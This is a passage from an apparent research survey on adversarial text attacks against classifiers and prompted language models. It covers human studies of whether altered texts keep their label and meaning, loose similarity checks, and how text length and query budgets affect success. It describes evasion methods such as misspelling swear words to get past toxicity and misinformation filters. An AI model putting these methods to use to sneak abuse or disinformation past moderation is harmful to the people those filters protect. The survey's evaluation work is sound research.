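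It is easier to judge whether a misspelled insult keeps its meaning. Li and colleagues altered three swear words in an abusive comment, one of them by swapping two letters, and the comment's toxicity score from Google's Perspective fell from 92% to 22%. Readers would notice the odd spelling but would hardly call the comment polite, so the classifier is wrong.

The soup review with "chilly" and "curt" falls in between. The toy classifier gives it a P(negative) of 0.43 and labels it positive. The positive label is an error if nine out of ten readers still take the review for a complaint. If only five do, the review has become ambiguous and 0.43 is a reasonable estimate.

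Keeping the label is also different from keeping the meaning. Replacing "soup" with "stew" changes what the review says but not whether it is a complaint. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the reverse: if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Some researchers have asked people to label the altered texts and others have asked whether the meaning survived, and the answers differ greatly.

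### Why automatic checks miss changes of meaning

Attacks check meaning automatically because asking people about every candidate would be far too slow. One check compares the embeddings of the old and new words. Ordinary embeddings reflect the contexts in which a word appears, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. Li and colleagues found that in word2vec, a widely used set of embeddings, the nearest neighbour of "worst" could be "better".

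Counter-fitted embeddings largely fix this problem, but they are poor at separating synonyms that fit the context from synonyms that belong to a different sense of the word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News and tested whether similarity in these embeddings could separate true synonyms from bad substitutes. On their measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The embeddings scored 0.980 when the bad substitutes were antonyms, but only 0.627 when they were synonyms from a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits, but "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" only in the sense of pressing someone to act.

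PWWS, a score-based attack, takes its replacements from the WordNet dictionary without checking which sense of the original word the sentence uses. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 of its replacements and classed only about 20% as synonyms in the right sense and 75% as synonyms in the wrong sense. They used software to identify the sense of each original word, so some of these classifications are probably wrong.

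The lists that other attacks choose from look even worse. The 30 nearest words in the counter-fitted embeddings included an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and BERT's top 30 predictions for a hidden word included an average of 0.08. But this test is very strict. WordNet lists only one other word for the relevant sense of "recommend", so even an ideal list of 30 could score no higher than 1 for that word. "Impolite" might also be a good substitute for "rude" even if WordNet doesn't list them as synonyms.

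The other common check compares sentence embeddings, but its score barely changes when one decisive word is replaced. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news item and measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words left the score at roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often set the minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee explain that most sentence encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

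Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that people accepted a replacement more often when either score was higher. But a high score far from guarantees a good replacement. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, and people accepted only 3% of its replacements.

### What people say about the label

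Li and colleagues asked 297 online workers to label 500 original texts and 500 texts altered by TextBugger, all drawn from IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments. All the altered texts had fooled a classifier. The workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts, and most of their errors were on a few ambiguous texts. This is good evidence that TextBugger preserves labels, as one would expect of an attack that relies mainly on misspellings.

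In a smaller test, TextFooler's developers took 100 film-review sentences altered to fool an LSTM, mixed them with the originals, and had two native English speakers label them. The labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time.

Xu and colleagues' findings on short Yelp reviews were much less favourable. They tested TextFooler, HotFlip and TYC at weak and strong attack levels, where the method could reach them. For each combination, they drew 25 reviews whose classifier label had changed from positive to negative and 25 whose label had changed the other way. Workers saw only the altered review and chose "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". TextFooler and HotFlip preserved the original sentiment better than TYC, but all three tended to lose it. Xu's team writes that the methods in a way "cheat" by reversing the review's sentiment.

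The team describes this as a trade-off between attack strength and preserving sentiment. Its results don't fully fit that description, because agreement with the original label was higher at the strong level than at the weak one. With 50 reviews per combination, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the study is better evidence of a general problem than of differences between levels.

The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), compares nine attacks under the same conditions. The researchers showed each of 378 participants five original and five altered reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes, but never two versions of the same review. The altered reviews had fooled DistilBERT.

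| Texts | Correctly labelled by people |
|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' attack | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% |

FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack. IGA and PSO also evolve a population of texts, while CLARE, like BERT-Attack and BAE, takes its words from a masked language model. These last three attacks did badly, and people labelled BAE's and CLARE's texts little better than chance. TextFooler's result did not differ significantly from that of the originals, so this independent test did not contradict the claim that TextFooler usually preserves labels.

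Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class, but people also mislabelled 11% of the originals. If each altered text either kept its sentiment or completely reversed it, and people made mistakes at the same rate as on the originals, then about 22% of the texts had reversed. If each text instead either kept its sentiment or became so unclear that people had to guess, about 44% had become unclear.

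### What people say about the meaning

Ratings of whether altered texts keep their meaning depend heavily on the question raters are asked. TextFooler's developers asked whether each altered sentence was similar to its original, ambiguous or dissimilar. They scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and reported an average of 0.91. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two passages similar merely because they share most of their words, a weakness sentence encoders share. The team instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below the 4 the team considers acceptable.

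One of TextFooler's altered sentences helps explain the low ratings. The original praised three film-makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which the attack changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the altered sentence to be negative.

Hauser and colleagues asked workers whether replacing a single word, highlighted within an 11-word extract, preserved the meaning. They collected 100 replacements from each of four attacks, showed each one to ten workers, and counted it as valid if the average answer was at least "somewhat agree". By this standard, 24% of TextFooler's replacements were valid, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. In a trial run on pairs of words, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both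 words fit the same sentences.

The team then estimated how many complete texts were valid, which required every replacement in the text to be valid. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the share of successful texts with i replacements, the estimate is

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

With q = 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, compared with 6% for two replacements and 1% for three. Averaging these chances over the texts gave about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE, so the paper claims that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

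Nobody rated those complete texts. The formula treats replacements as independent, but some texts probably contain several words with good synonyms while others contain none, which would make the share of valid texts higher than estimated. Hauser's team argues that the estimate is still generous, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each one is acceptable alone.

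The estimate also doesn't mean that the classifier was right 96% of the time, because many of the replacements that people rejected would have left the correct label unchanged. A reader can think that "chilly" and "cold" differ in meaning and still recognise a complaint about the soup. People in Dyrmishi's study gave the correct label to 86% of TextFooler's texts. The title *BERT is Robust!* therefore claims more than the ratings show.

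### Success rates under stricter rules

Both teams also reran TextFooler under stricter rules. The software version they used accepts words with a similarity of 0.5, below the 0.7 in the attack's published description. Hauser and colleagues found a second loophole in the program, which follows the attack's pseudocode and compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original. The table shows the success rate against BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words.

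| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Compared with | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Closing the loophole cut the success rate on AG News by 60 points without changing either threshold.

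Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp, from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR. People now agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning, with ratings between 3.94 and 4.18. Most of the drop in success rate came from the word threshold. Without it, the success rate on Yelp was 74.6%, compared with 22.9% without the sentence threshold and 5.8% without the grammar checker.

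The team also found that loose rules had distorted a comparison between attacks. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, but when both searches used TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of MR sentences and TextFooler's on 91.1%. The genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries.

The low attack success rates under strict rules don't prove that BERT is safe on the texts where the attacks failed. Hauser and colleagues point out that Morris's thresholds also reject replacements that people accepted. An attack may also miss valid altered texts. These tests cover only word replacement, not misspelling or paraphrase.

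Strict rules can also introduce grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee found that the counter-fitted embeddings often place another form of the same word closer to the original than a true synonym, so a high threshold favours changes such as a wrong verb ending. The grammar checker misses most of these errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported only 0.97 errors.

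Some of the surviving examples are nevertheless convincing. One review advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" made BERT label the review positive, though the advice is just as unfavourable.

Hauser's team suggests that many of the flips occur because the substitutes are rare words. In the Yelp training data, the words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 4,240 times, while their substitutes occurred 19 times. BERT had learned little about the substitutes, just as the toy classifier has no weight for "impolite". This is a real weakness, but it is fairly easy to reduce. Adding texts with randomly chosen substitutes to the training data cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90.5% to 29.8%.

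### Whether readers notice

An altered text can keep its label and still look tampered with. Participants in Dyrmishi's study suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. They could identify about half of the changed words.

When Li and colleagues asked workers to mark suspicious words, the workers found 30.1% of TextBugger's changes, compared with 38.0% of the mistakes already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest changes to spot and replaced words the hardest.

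In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They collected 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences. The third column gives the share rated 4 or 5, meaning the rater thought a computer had probably or certainly altered the text.

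| Texts | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi and colleagues' misspelling attack | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

The differences are small, and those for TextFooler and the genetic attack fall just short of statistical significance. Of 315 sentences that three people rated, only 43 got the same rating from all three.

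Tonni and colleagues suggest that their results match the 60% in Dyrmishi's study if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion. But by that rule, people were also suspicious of 61% of the originals, compared with 21% in the earlier study. More likely, people are quite unsure, which a yes-or-no question can't show.

The two studies also disagree about which attack produces more suspicious texts. Participants in Dyrmishi's study found 61.5% of TextFooler's texts suspicious and 50.6% of BAE's, while Tonni's raters found BAE's more suspicious. Tonni's team has no explanation for the difference. If Dyrmishi's ranking is right, BAE's texts look more natural than TextFooler's, but far more of them no longer fit their original label.

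### Does it matter if readers notice?

Chen and colleagues, who built Advbench, think researchers worry too much about hiding changes to the text. A person posting abuse wants to get past the filter and have the victim understand the message, and does not care if the spelling looks strange. The team therefore treats success, preserving the message and using few queries as the main goals, and small changes and good grammar as secondary.

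In one example, PWWS altered a vulgar sentence about a toaster by replacing "toaster" with "wassailer", which made the sentence almost incomprehensible. An attack in the style of real users put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end. These changes are conspicuous but leave the message intact.

Human raters confirmed the pattern. They scored how well altered texts kept the attacker's message, with 2 as the maximum:

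| Attack | Toxic comments | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| DeepWordBug, lighter setting | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| PWWS | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| TextFooler | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.35 | 0.45 |

ROCKET and DeepWordBug, which misspell words, did better on both tasks than the attacks that replace words. An insult rarely has an equally offensive synonym, so replacing it tends to remove what made the comment toxic.

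Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that appearance matters because fake news, spam and phishing must convince people after getting past the software. They argue that a phishing email with awkward wording will put its target on guard. Chen's team accepts that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Both sides agree that the altered text must keep its message, and they differ only on how much it matters if a reader notices the changes. This depends on who the reader is. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally shared document, who know that someone has altered it to avoid detection and don't mind.

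For an abuse filter, the right test is whether people still understand the insult, so attacks with visible misspellings should still count as successful. Phishing messages and fake reviews must also seem genuine to someone who has never seen the original. Showing raters both versions side by side would be too strict a test of whether the text seems genuine, because real targets see only the altered text.

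A researcher testing whether a classifier understands ordinary language needs a different standard. People must still give the altered text its original label, and the wording should be something a person might plausibly write, but each new word need not mean exactly the same as the old one. Hauser's rule is better suited to testing attacks described as using only synonyms.

Adversarial training depends most directly on correct labels, because the classifier learns from each altered text paired with its original label. If "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" goes into the training data as praise, the classifier learns from a wrong label. Morris and colleagues trained BERT on MR with either 7,382 examples from TextFooler or 825 from their stricter version. The TextFooler examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences, while the stricter ones slightly raised it. Neither set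 made the classifier significantly harder to attack.

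## How the length of a text changes the difficulty of an attack

The texts in these experiments range from film-review sentences of about 20 words to news articles of nearly 900. The results are mixed on whether long texts are easier to attack. In one experiment, some classifiers failed on almost every film review of more than 300 tokens, while in another, several attacks failed on texts of more than 1,000 words.

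Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. An attack can be difficult in four ways:

- it has a low success rate;
- it has to change a large share of the words;
- it has to change a large number of words;
- it needs many queries.

An attack that changes 3 words in a 20-word sentence changes 15% of it, while one that changes 10 words in a 200-word review changes 5%. The review is therefore easier to attack if difficulty is measured by the percentage of words changed, but harder if it is measured by the number.

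### More combinations, but also more evidence

The usual argument that long texts are easier starts from the number of possible versions. Suppose every word has four synonyms and the attacker may change at most k of the n words. The number of permitted versions, including the original, is

Σ C(n, i) · 4ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i words out of n. With a limit of 10%, a 20-word sentence allows two changes and has 1 + 80 + 3,040 = 3,121 versions. A 152-word review, the average length on Yelp, allows 15 changes and has about 2 × 10²⁹. If every version had the same small chance of fooling the classifier, the review would almost certainly have one that works. Xu and colleagues make a similar argument about single words: a longer text is more likely to contain a "vulnerable spot".

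However, a longer negative review usually contains more complaints. Repeating the soup review four times gives a text of 52 words with s = −6.8. Replacing "rude" with "curt" adds 1.2 to s, and replacing "cold" with "chilly" adds 0.8, so the attacker has to replace all four uses of "rude" and three of the four uses of "cold" to bring s above 0. That is seven changes in 52 words (13%), compared with two in 13 (15%) for the single review.

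The extra combinations hardly help. With only these two swaps available, the single review has four versions, and one of them flips the label. The repeated review has 256 versions, of which five flip the label and another four leave s at exactly 0. The share of versions that flip the label therefore falls from 25% to 2%.

The share of changed words falls slightly because the second swap in the single review takes s to +0.3, when anything above 0 would do. That excess matters less over 52 words, but the share never drops below 12.5%, however many times the review repeats.

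Padding a review does not increase the number of changes the attacker needs. If the customer adds 39 words about the parking and the view, all with weight 0, the attacker still needs two changes, which are now 4% of the text. Real reviews fall somewhere between repetition and padding, so the effect of length depends on how much of the extra text affects the classifier's score.

### TextFooler from 20 words to 885

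Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on five datasets with very different average text lengths. The table gives their results for BERT. The numbers of words changed are rough because they are the average share of words changed multiplied by the average text length.

| Dataset | Average words | Success rate | Share changed | Words changed | Queries | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.6% | 16.7% | 3 | 166 | 8.3 |
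| AG News | 43 | 86.7% | 22.0% | 9 | 357 | 8.3 |
| Yelp | 152 | 93.2% | 13.9% | 21 | 827 | 5.4 |
| IMDB | 215 | 85.0% | 6.1% | 13 | 1,134 | 5.3 |
| Fake news | 885 | 80.3% | 11.7% | 104 | 4,403 | 5.0 |

The number of queries is the only measure that rises steadily with text length. TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words and the rest to test replacements. The total grows a little more slowly than the length of the text. The success rate shows no clear trend. The share of changed words is highest for AG News, the second-shortest dataset, and lowest for IMDB, the second-longest.

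The five datasets differ in much more than length. In a news item, names, places and technical terms can all indicate the topic, which may be why the attack has to replace so many of them. Most of a long film review often describes the plot, which adds words but gives little evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

BERT processes at most 512 tokens, so in the fake-news row, replacing words at the end of an 885-word article cannot affect its prediction. If all of the roughly 104 changed words are in the part that BERT processes, the attack changed at least a fifth of that part, compared with 11.7% of the whole article.

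### Short and long film reviews

MR and IMDB allow a fairer comparison because both consist of opinions about films. IMDB reviews are about 11 times as long as MR sentences. Against BERT, TextFooler changed about four times as many words on IMDB as on MR and used seven times as many queries, with almost the same success rate.

Li and colleagues found much the same with TextBugger. Across their ten black-box targets, its success rate averaged 90.2% on MR and 89.2% on IMDB. It was higher on IMDB for six targets and on MR for the other four. Against fastText it rose from 65.5% on MR to 85.4% on IMDB, while against Mashape it fell from 94.8% to 65.7%. The attack took between 1.4 and 6.4 times as long on IMDB as on MR, depending on the target.

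The same experiments included DeepWordBug, which changed 10% of the words in both datasets. Its average success rate was 62.5% on MR and 51.1% on IMDB. The longer IMDB reviews were therefore somewhat harder to attack at the same share of changed words, even though the attack changed far more words in each one. This would be expected if long reviews contain more evidence for their labels.

Li's team also tested TextBugger on documents of different lengths, up to 200 words, using Google's, IBM's and Microsoft's services. Its success rate barely changed with length. It changed more words in longer documents on IBM's and Microsoft's services, but hardly any more on Google's. The attack also moved the confidence score less for longer documents on Google's and IBM's services.

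When TextBugger attacked IBM's service, the total length of the sentences it altered rose sharply with document length for documents of up to about 60 words, but hardly changed beyond that. The extra sentences in longer documents apparently had little influence on the label, which fits the TextBugger team's view that only a few sentences in a review express the opinion.

### Yelp reviews with different length limits

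Xu and colleagues compared attacks on two datasets of Yelp reviews with different length limits. One has reviews of at most 50 tokens, averaging 34 words, and the other has reviews of at most 200 tokens, averaging 82 words. They compared the attacks at roughly equal strength. HotFlip and TextFooler produced texts that were more fluent and closer to the originals on the longer reviews than on the shorter ones.

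This supports the "vulnerable spot" explanation less than it appears to. The team measured closeness by shared words and phrases and by semantic similarity, and both tend to rise when the same number of changes is spread over a longer text. Changing three words leaves about 96% of an 82-word review intact, but only 91% of a 34-word one. The better scores show that the attacks changed a smaller share of each review, but not that they needed fewer changes.

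The classifier for the longer reviews also had more training data, with 2 million examples compared with 407,000 for the shorter reviews. Xu's team suspects that more training data makes a classifier harder to attack, because TYC, another attack they tested, produced worse texts on the longer reviews. If so, length may help HotFlip and TextFooler more than the results suggest. But the length of the reviews could also explain TYC's worse texts, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of training data.

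Limiting each attack to a single word removes the problem with the similarity scores. Under this limit, TextFooler lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on the shorter Yelp reviews and 4 on the longer ones, while HotFlip lowered it by 4 and 7 points, respectively. Longer reviews contain more words to choose from, but only HotFlip was more effective on them.

The film-review sentences, which average 22 words, were by far the easiest to attack. One change lowered accuracy by 29 points with TextFooler and 49 with HotFlip. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The classifier had only about 8,000 training examples, and film critics write more descriptively and ambiguously than restaurant customers, who tend to use words like "awesome" and "awful". The classifier was also right on only 78.8% of the unaltered sentences, compared with about 97% of the short Yelp reviews, so it was probably close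 to the wrong answer on many sentences before the attack began.

### Query budgets and time limits

Two experiments on IMDB give opposite answers about length, and the number of queries each allowed probably explains much of the difference.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested DiffuseDef, a defence that adds random noise to a classifier's internal representation of a text and then removes it with a trained denoiser. They ran TextFooler on this defence and several others, and measured the share of reviews on which the attack failed. For every classifier except one, that share fell as the reviews got longer. For InfoBERT and FreeLB++, two methods of training a classifier to resist attacks, it was almost zero above 300 tokens. It also fell for the DiffuseDef classifiers, but much less steeply.

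The team's explanation is that longer texts allow more adversarial examples. Their rules also allowed 50 queries per token and changes to up to 10% of the tokens, so on a 300-token review the attacker could make up to 15,000 queries and change up to 30 tokens. A long review therefore gave the attacker more versions to choose from and enough queries to search through them.

When Asthana and colleagues built the TCAB collection, they allowed at most 500 queries per text, whatever its length. TextFooler, TextBugger, BAE, DeepWordBug and IGA all failed on texts of more than 1,000 words. TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words, so on a text that long it runs out of queries before it replaces anything.

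The limit also affects ordinary reviews. TextFooler succeeded on 94% of SST-2 sentences but only 51% of IMDB reviews. This is expected because Jin's team found that it needed an average of 1,134 queries to attack BERT on IMDB. Nine of the twelve attacks did worse on IMDB than on SST-2. One exception was VIPER, which replaces letters with similar-looking ones. Its success rate rose from 63% on SST-2 to 88% on IMDB.

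A fixed limit on queries is probably closer to what an outsider faces, because a service that restricts use normally counts submissions, not words. For such a service, length offers some protection against attacks that query every word, but much less against an attacker who can run a copy of the classifier.

Time limits have a similar effect. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure. On SatNews, a dataset of satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, every run of the CLARE attack against the two defended classifiers timed out, so their accuracy was the same after the attack as before it. This reflects the slowness of the attack more than the robustness of the classifiers.

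A query budget that grows with text length can still favour short or long texts. Guo and colleagues, who developed LBA, based their budgets on the number of queries TextFooler normally needs. Their smallest budgets allowed 50 queries on MR, 100 on AG News, 200 on Yelp and 400 on IMDB. That is 2.5 queries per word on MR, but 1.3 on Yelp and 1.9 on IMDB.

With few queries per word, an attack may also change many more words than necessary. All the label-only attacks in that experiment fooled BERT on the same 87.3% of IMDB reviews, because they shared a random start. LBA then reduced the changes to about 9 words per review, TextHoaxer to 30 and the genetic search to 49. On MR, the same three attacks ended with about 3, 4 and 6 changed words. The number of words an attack changes is therefore only an upper limit on how many changes a text needs, and for long texts it can be far above the minimum.

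### Length or subject matter?

Huang and colleagues attacked RoBERTa on five datasets. Three of them, SpamAssassin, IMDB and LUN (a dataset of reliable and unreliable news), have texts of similar length but very different subjects. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy before and after two of the attacks.

| Dataset | Average words | Before attack | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
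| AG News | 38 | 94.5% | 22.1% | 29.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 97.6% | 36.2% | 54.6% |
| IMDB | 231 | 94.8% | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| LUN | 270 | 99.5% | 64.6% | 57.2% |
| SatNews | 385 | 95.5% | 50.7% | 51.3% |

SpamAssassin emails and IMDB reviews have almost the same average length, but accuracy under TextFooler is more than four times as high on the emails. Comparing only AG News with IMDB suggests that long texts are easier to attack, while comparing AG News with LUN suggests the opposite. Huang's team notes that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, whereas fake-news detectors typically rely on features throughout a text.

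The time limit may have helped the longer texts in this table, but CERT-ED also provides a measure that does not involve running an attack. The defended classifier deletes each word with probability p, labels what is left, and repeats this many times. The label that comes up most often wins. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability pʳ, a random deletion removes all of them, and the classifier then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. The winning label is safe as long as its lead over the runner-up is greater than

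2(1 − pʳ)

With p = 0.9, certifying a prediction against two replaced words requires a lead of more than 38 percentage points, and certifying it against six requires more than 94. Seven would require a lead above 100 points, so the method can certify at most six. The same guarantee covers inserted and deleted words. Because the classifier can only estimate the votes from a sample, each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

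At this deletion rate, the median text was certified against three edits on AG News, two on IMDB and six on both SpamAssassin and LUN. The guarantee was weaker for IMDB than for AG News even though random deletion leaves about 23 words of an average IMDB review and only four of an average AG News item. Apparently, it is easier to identify the topic of a news item from four words than an opinion about a film from 23.

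Length can still help a defence of this kind, because a longer text leaves the classifier more words after the deletions. This may explain why RSMI, which combines random noise with masked words, was the only defence in the DiffuseDef experiment that resisted TextFooler better as the reviews got longer.

Results on misinformation also suggest that length affects the number of queries more than the success rate. In Fazla and colleagues' tests, BERT-Attack needed eight to ten times as many queries for partisan news articles and Twitter threads as for propaganda sentences. Compared with the sentences, its success rate was higher on the articles but lower on the threads.

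### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

In their OASIS experiments, Chen and colleagues set the same limits on queries, changed words and similarity for all texts. The table compares success rates on SST-2 sentences with those on Yelp reviews, which average 133 words by the team's count. The OASIS sequence includes HQA-Attack but not LimeAttack.

| Victim model | OASIS: SST-2 → Yelp | HQA-Attack: SST-2 → Yelp | LimeAttack: SST-2 → Yelp |
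|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 52.3% → 85.2% | 36.5% → 81.4% | 35.3% → 31.4% |
| LSTM | 38.7% → 89.3% | 28.4% → 81.4% | 28.6% → 29.1% |
| DistilBERT | 44.8% → 75.1% | 43.8% → 73.9% | 31.6% → 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0% → 64.2% | 37.5% → 61.3% | 22.9% → 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 48.7% → 40.1% | 18.5% → 16.1% | 47.2% → 38.3% |

Against the four trained classifiers, OASIS did much better on the long reviews. The 10% limit on changed words probably explains part of the difference, because it often allows only one change in a sentence. On Yelp, OASIS changed five or six words on average against these classifiers, more than the limit would allow in almost any single sentence.

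The soup review shows how a percentage limit can make long texts easier to attack, even when the extra words only repeat the complaint. Suppose the attacker replaces "rude" with "impolite" and "cold" with "icy", and both replacements have weight 0. The attacker needs two changes in the single review, but a 10% limit allows only one. The fourfold review requires five changes, which is exactly the number the limit allows.

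The similarity requirement also tends to be easier to meet in a long text, because each replacement has less effect on the embedding of the whole. TextBugger reports this effect. As documents got longer, the number of changed words rose on two services, but the similarity did not fall.

Whether a longer text helps the attacker also depends on the method. HQA-Attack, which starts from random replacements, gained 24 to 53 points against the trained classifiers. LimeAttack, which first ranks the words by random masking, did no better or did worse. In a long review, the words left after masking probably still express the opinion, so the label rarely changes and the attacker learns little about which words matter.

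Against zero-shot Qwen2.5, however, all three attacks did worse on Yelp's long reviews than on SST-2's sentences. The drop of 8.6 points for OASIS is too large to be chance with 1,000 texts per dataset. Fine-tuning the model reversed the effect of length. OASIS found the fine-tuned version slightly harder to fool than the zero-shot version on sentences, but much easier on long reviews.

Guo's team found a similar contrast between BERT and three older language models that answer a prompt. The table shows LBA's results with the smallest budgets. The number of words changed is again calculated from the average share of words changed and the average text length.

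| Victim model | Success: MR | Success: Yelp | Words changed: MR | Words changed: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 97.1% | 3 | 12 |
| Vicuna | 96.6% | 74.7% | 2 | 15 |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6% | 63.1% | 3 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 50.7% | 4 | 34 |

Attacks on BERT succeeded more often on long reviews than on sentences, but for attacks on the language models, the success rate was 21 to 26 points lower on long reviews. The smaller number of queries per word on Yelp may have contributed to this drop, but it probably doesn't fully explain it, since attacks on BERT had the same query budgets and their success rate rose. The random start alone determines whether these attacks succeed, and 200 queries are enough to try one replacement for every word in an average Yelp review.

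The number of words LBA had to change suggests that the models use long texts differently. Yelp reviews are 7.6 times as long as MR sentences, but LBA had to change only 4.4 times as many words in them to fool BERT. It had to change about 6.5 times as many for Vicuna and LLaMA 2 and 8.6 times as many for GPT-4o, so the share of words changed for GPT-4o rose slightly, from 19.8% on MR to 22.3% on Yelp. BERT treats much of a long review as padding, while GPT-4o's results look more like those of the repeated soup review, where each new complaint adds evidence.

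One possible reason is that fine-tuning teaches a classifier to rely on a few words that usually determine the label in its training data. A prompted model has no such training for the task and may take more of the review into account. Neither team tested this. The evidence also comes from only four fairly old language models and mainly from reviews. The paper calls its GPT-4o model by the name of a speech-generating version, so it is unclear exactly which model the team attacked.

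### Whether longer texts keep their label

Guo and colleagues also had ten volunteers label the sentiment of altered texts. They took 50 original texts from MR and 50 from IMDB and altered each one with five label-only attacks to fool BERT, using budgets of 100 queries on MR and 700 on IMDB. The shares of changed words in the table come from their main experiment, which used the same budgets.

| Attack | MR: words changed | MR: original label kept | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: original label kept |
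|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | 12.4% | 70.4% | 3.9% | 90.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 16.9% | 66.0% | 10.0% | 88.6% |
| HQA-Attack | 16.2% | 65.2% | 14.0% | 88.3% |
| LeapAttack | 17.0% | 67.5% | 10.9% | 86.9% |
| Genetic search | 27.2% | 62.8% | 19.9% | 64.4% |

For four of the five attacks, people recognised the original sentiment far more often in the long reviews. With 50 texts per dataset, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 15 points, so LBA's gap of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The exception was the genetic search, which changed a fifth of the words in each IMDB review. Readers did hardly better on those reviews than on the short sentences.

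With these budgets, LBA fooled BERT on 93.6% of MR sentences and 88.8% of IMDB reviews. Multiplying these rates by the share of altered texts that kept their label gives about 66% for MR and 80% for IMDB, which makes IMDB look easier to attack than MR. Both adjusted figures are probably a little low, because people also mislabel some unaltered reviews, and the team did not report how often its volunteers did.

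Label checks by GPT-4o, which covered all four datasets at the smallest budgets, suggest that a text's subject matters as well as its length. GPT-4o gave texts altered by LBA their original label 66.2% of the time on MR, 87.4% on AG News, 94.7% on Yelp and 91.9% on IMDB. AG News items are only about twice as long as MR sentences, but replacing a few words rarely changes a news story's topic, and the rate for altered items was close to the 89.4% of unaltered items that GPT-4o labelled correctly.

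Asthana's team found no such benefit from length. People gave the original label to 50.7% of the altered SST-2 texts and 52.4% of the altered IMDB reviews. Length helps preserve a review's label only if the attack leaves most of the text unchanged, and some of the twelve attacks that produced these texts change many words. The low figure for IMDB is therefore in line with the result for the genetic search.

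Short texts can be easier to attack under a stricter standard. If every replacement has to preserve the meaning of the original word, as in Hauser and colleagues' estimate, each extra replacement makes a valid text less likely. For 13 replacements, roughly TextFooler's average on IMDB, their formula gives about a one in a hundred million chance of a valid text, even if the review is still clearly negative.
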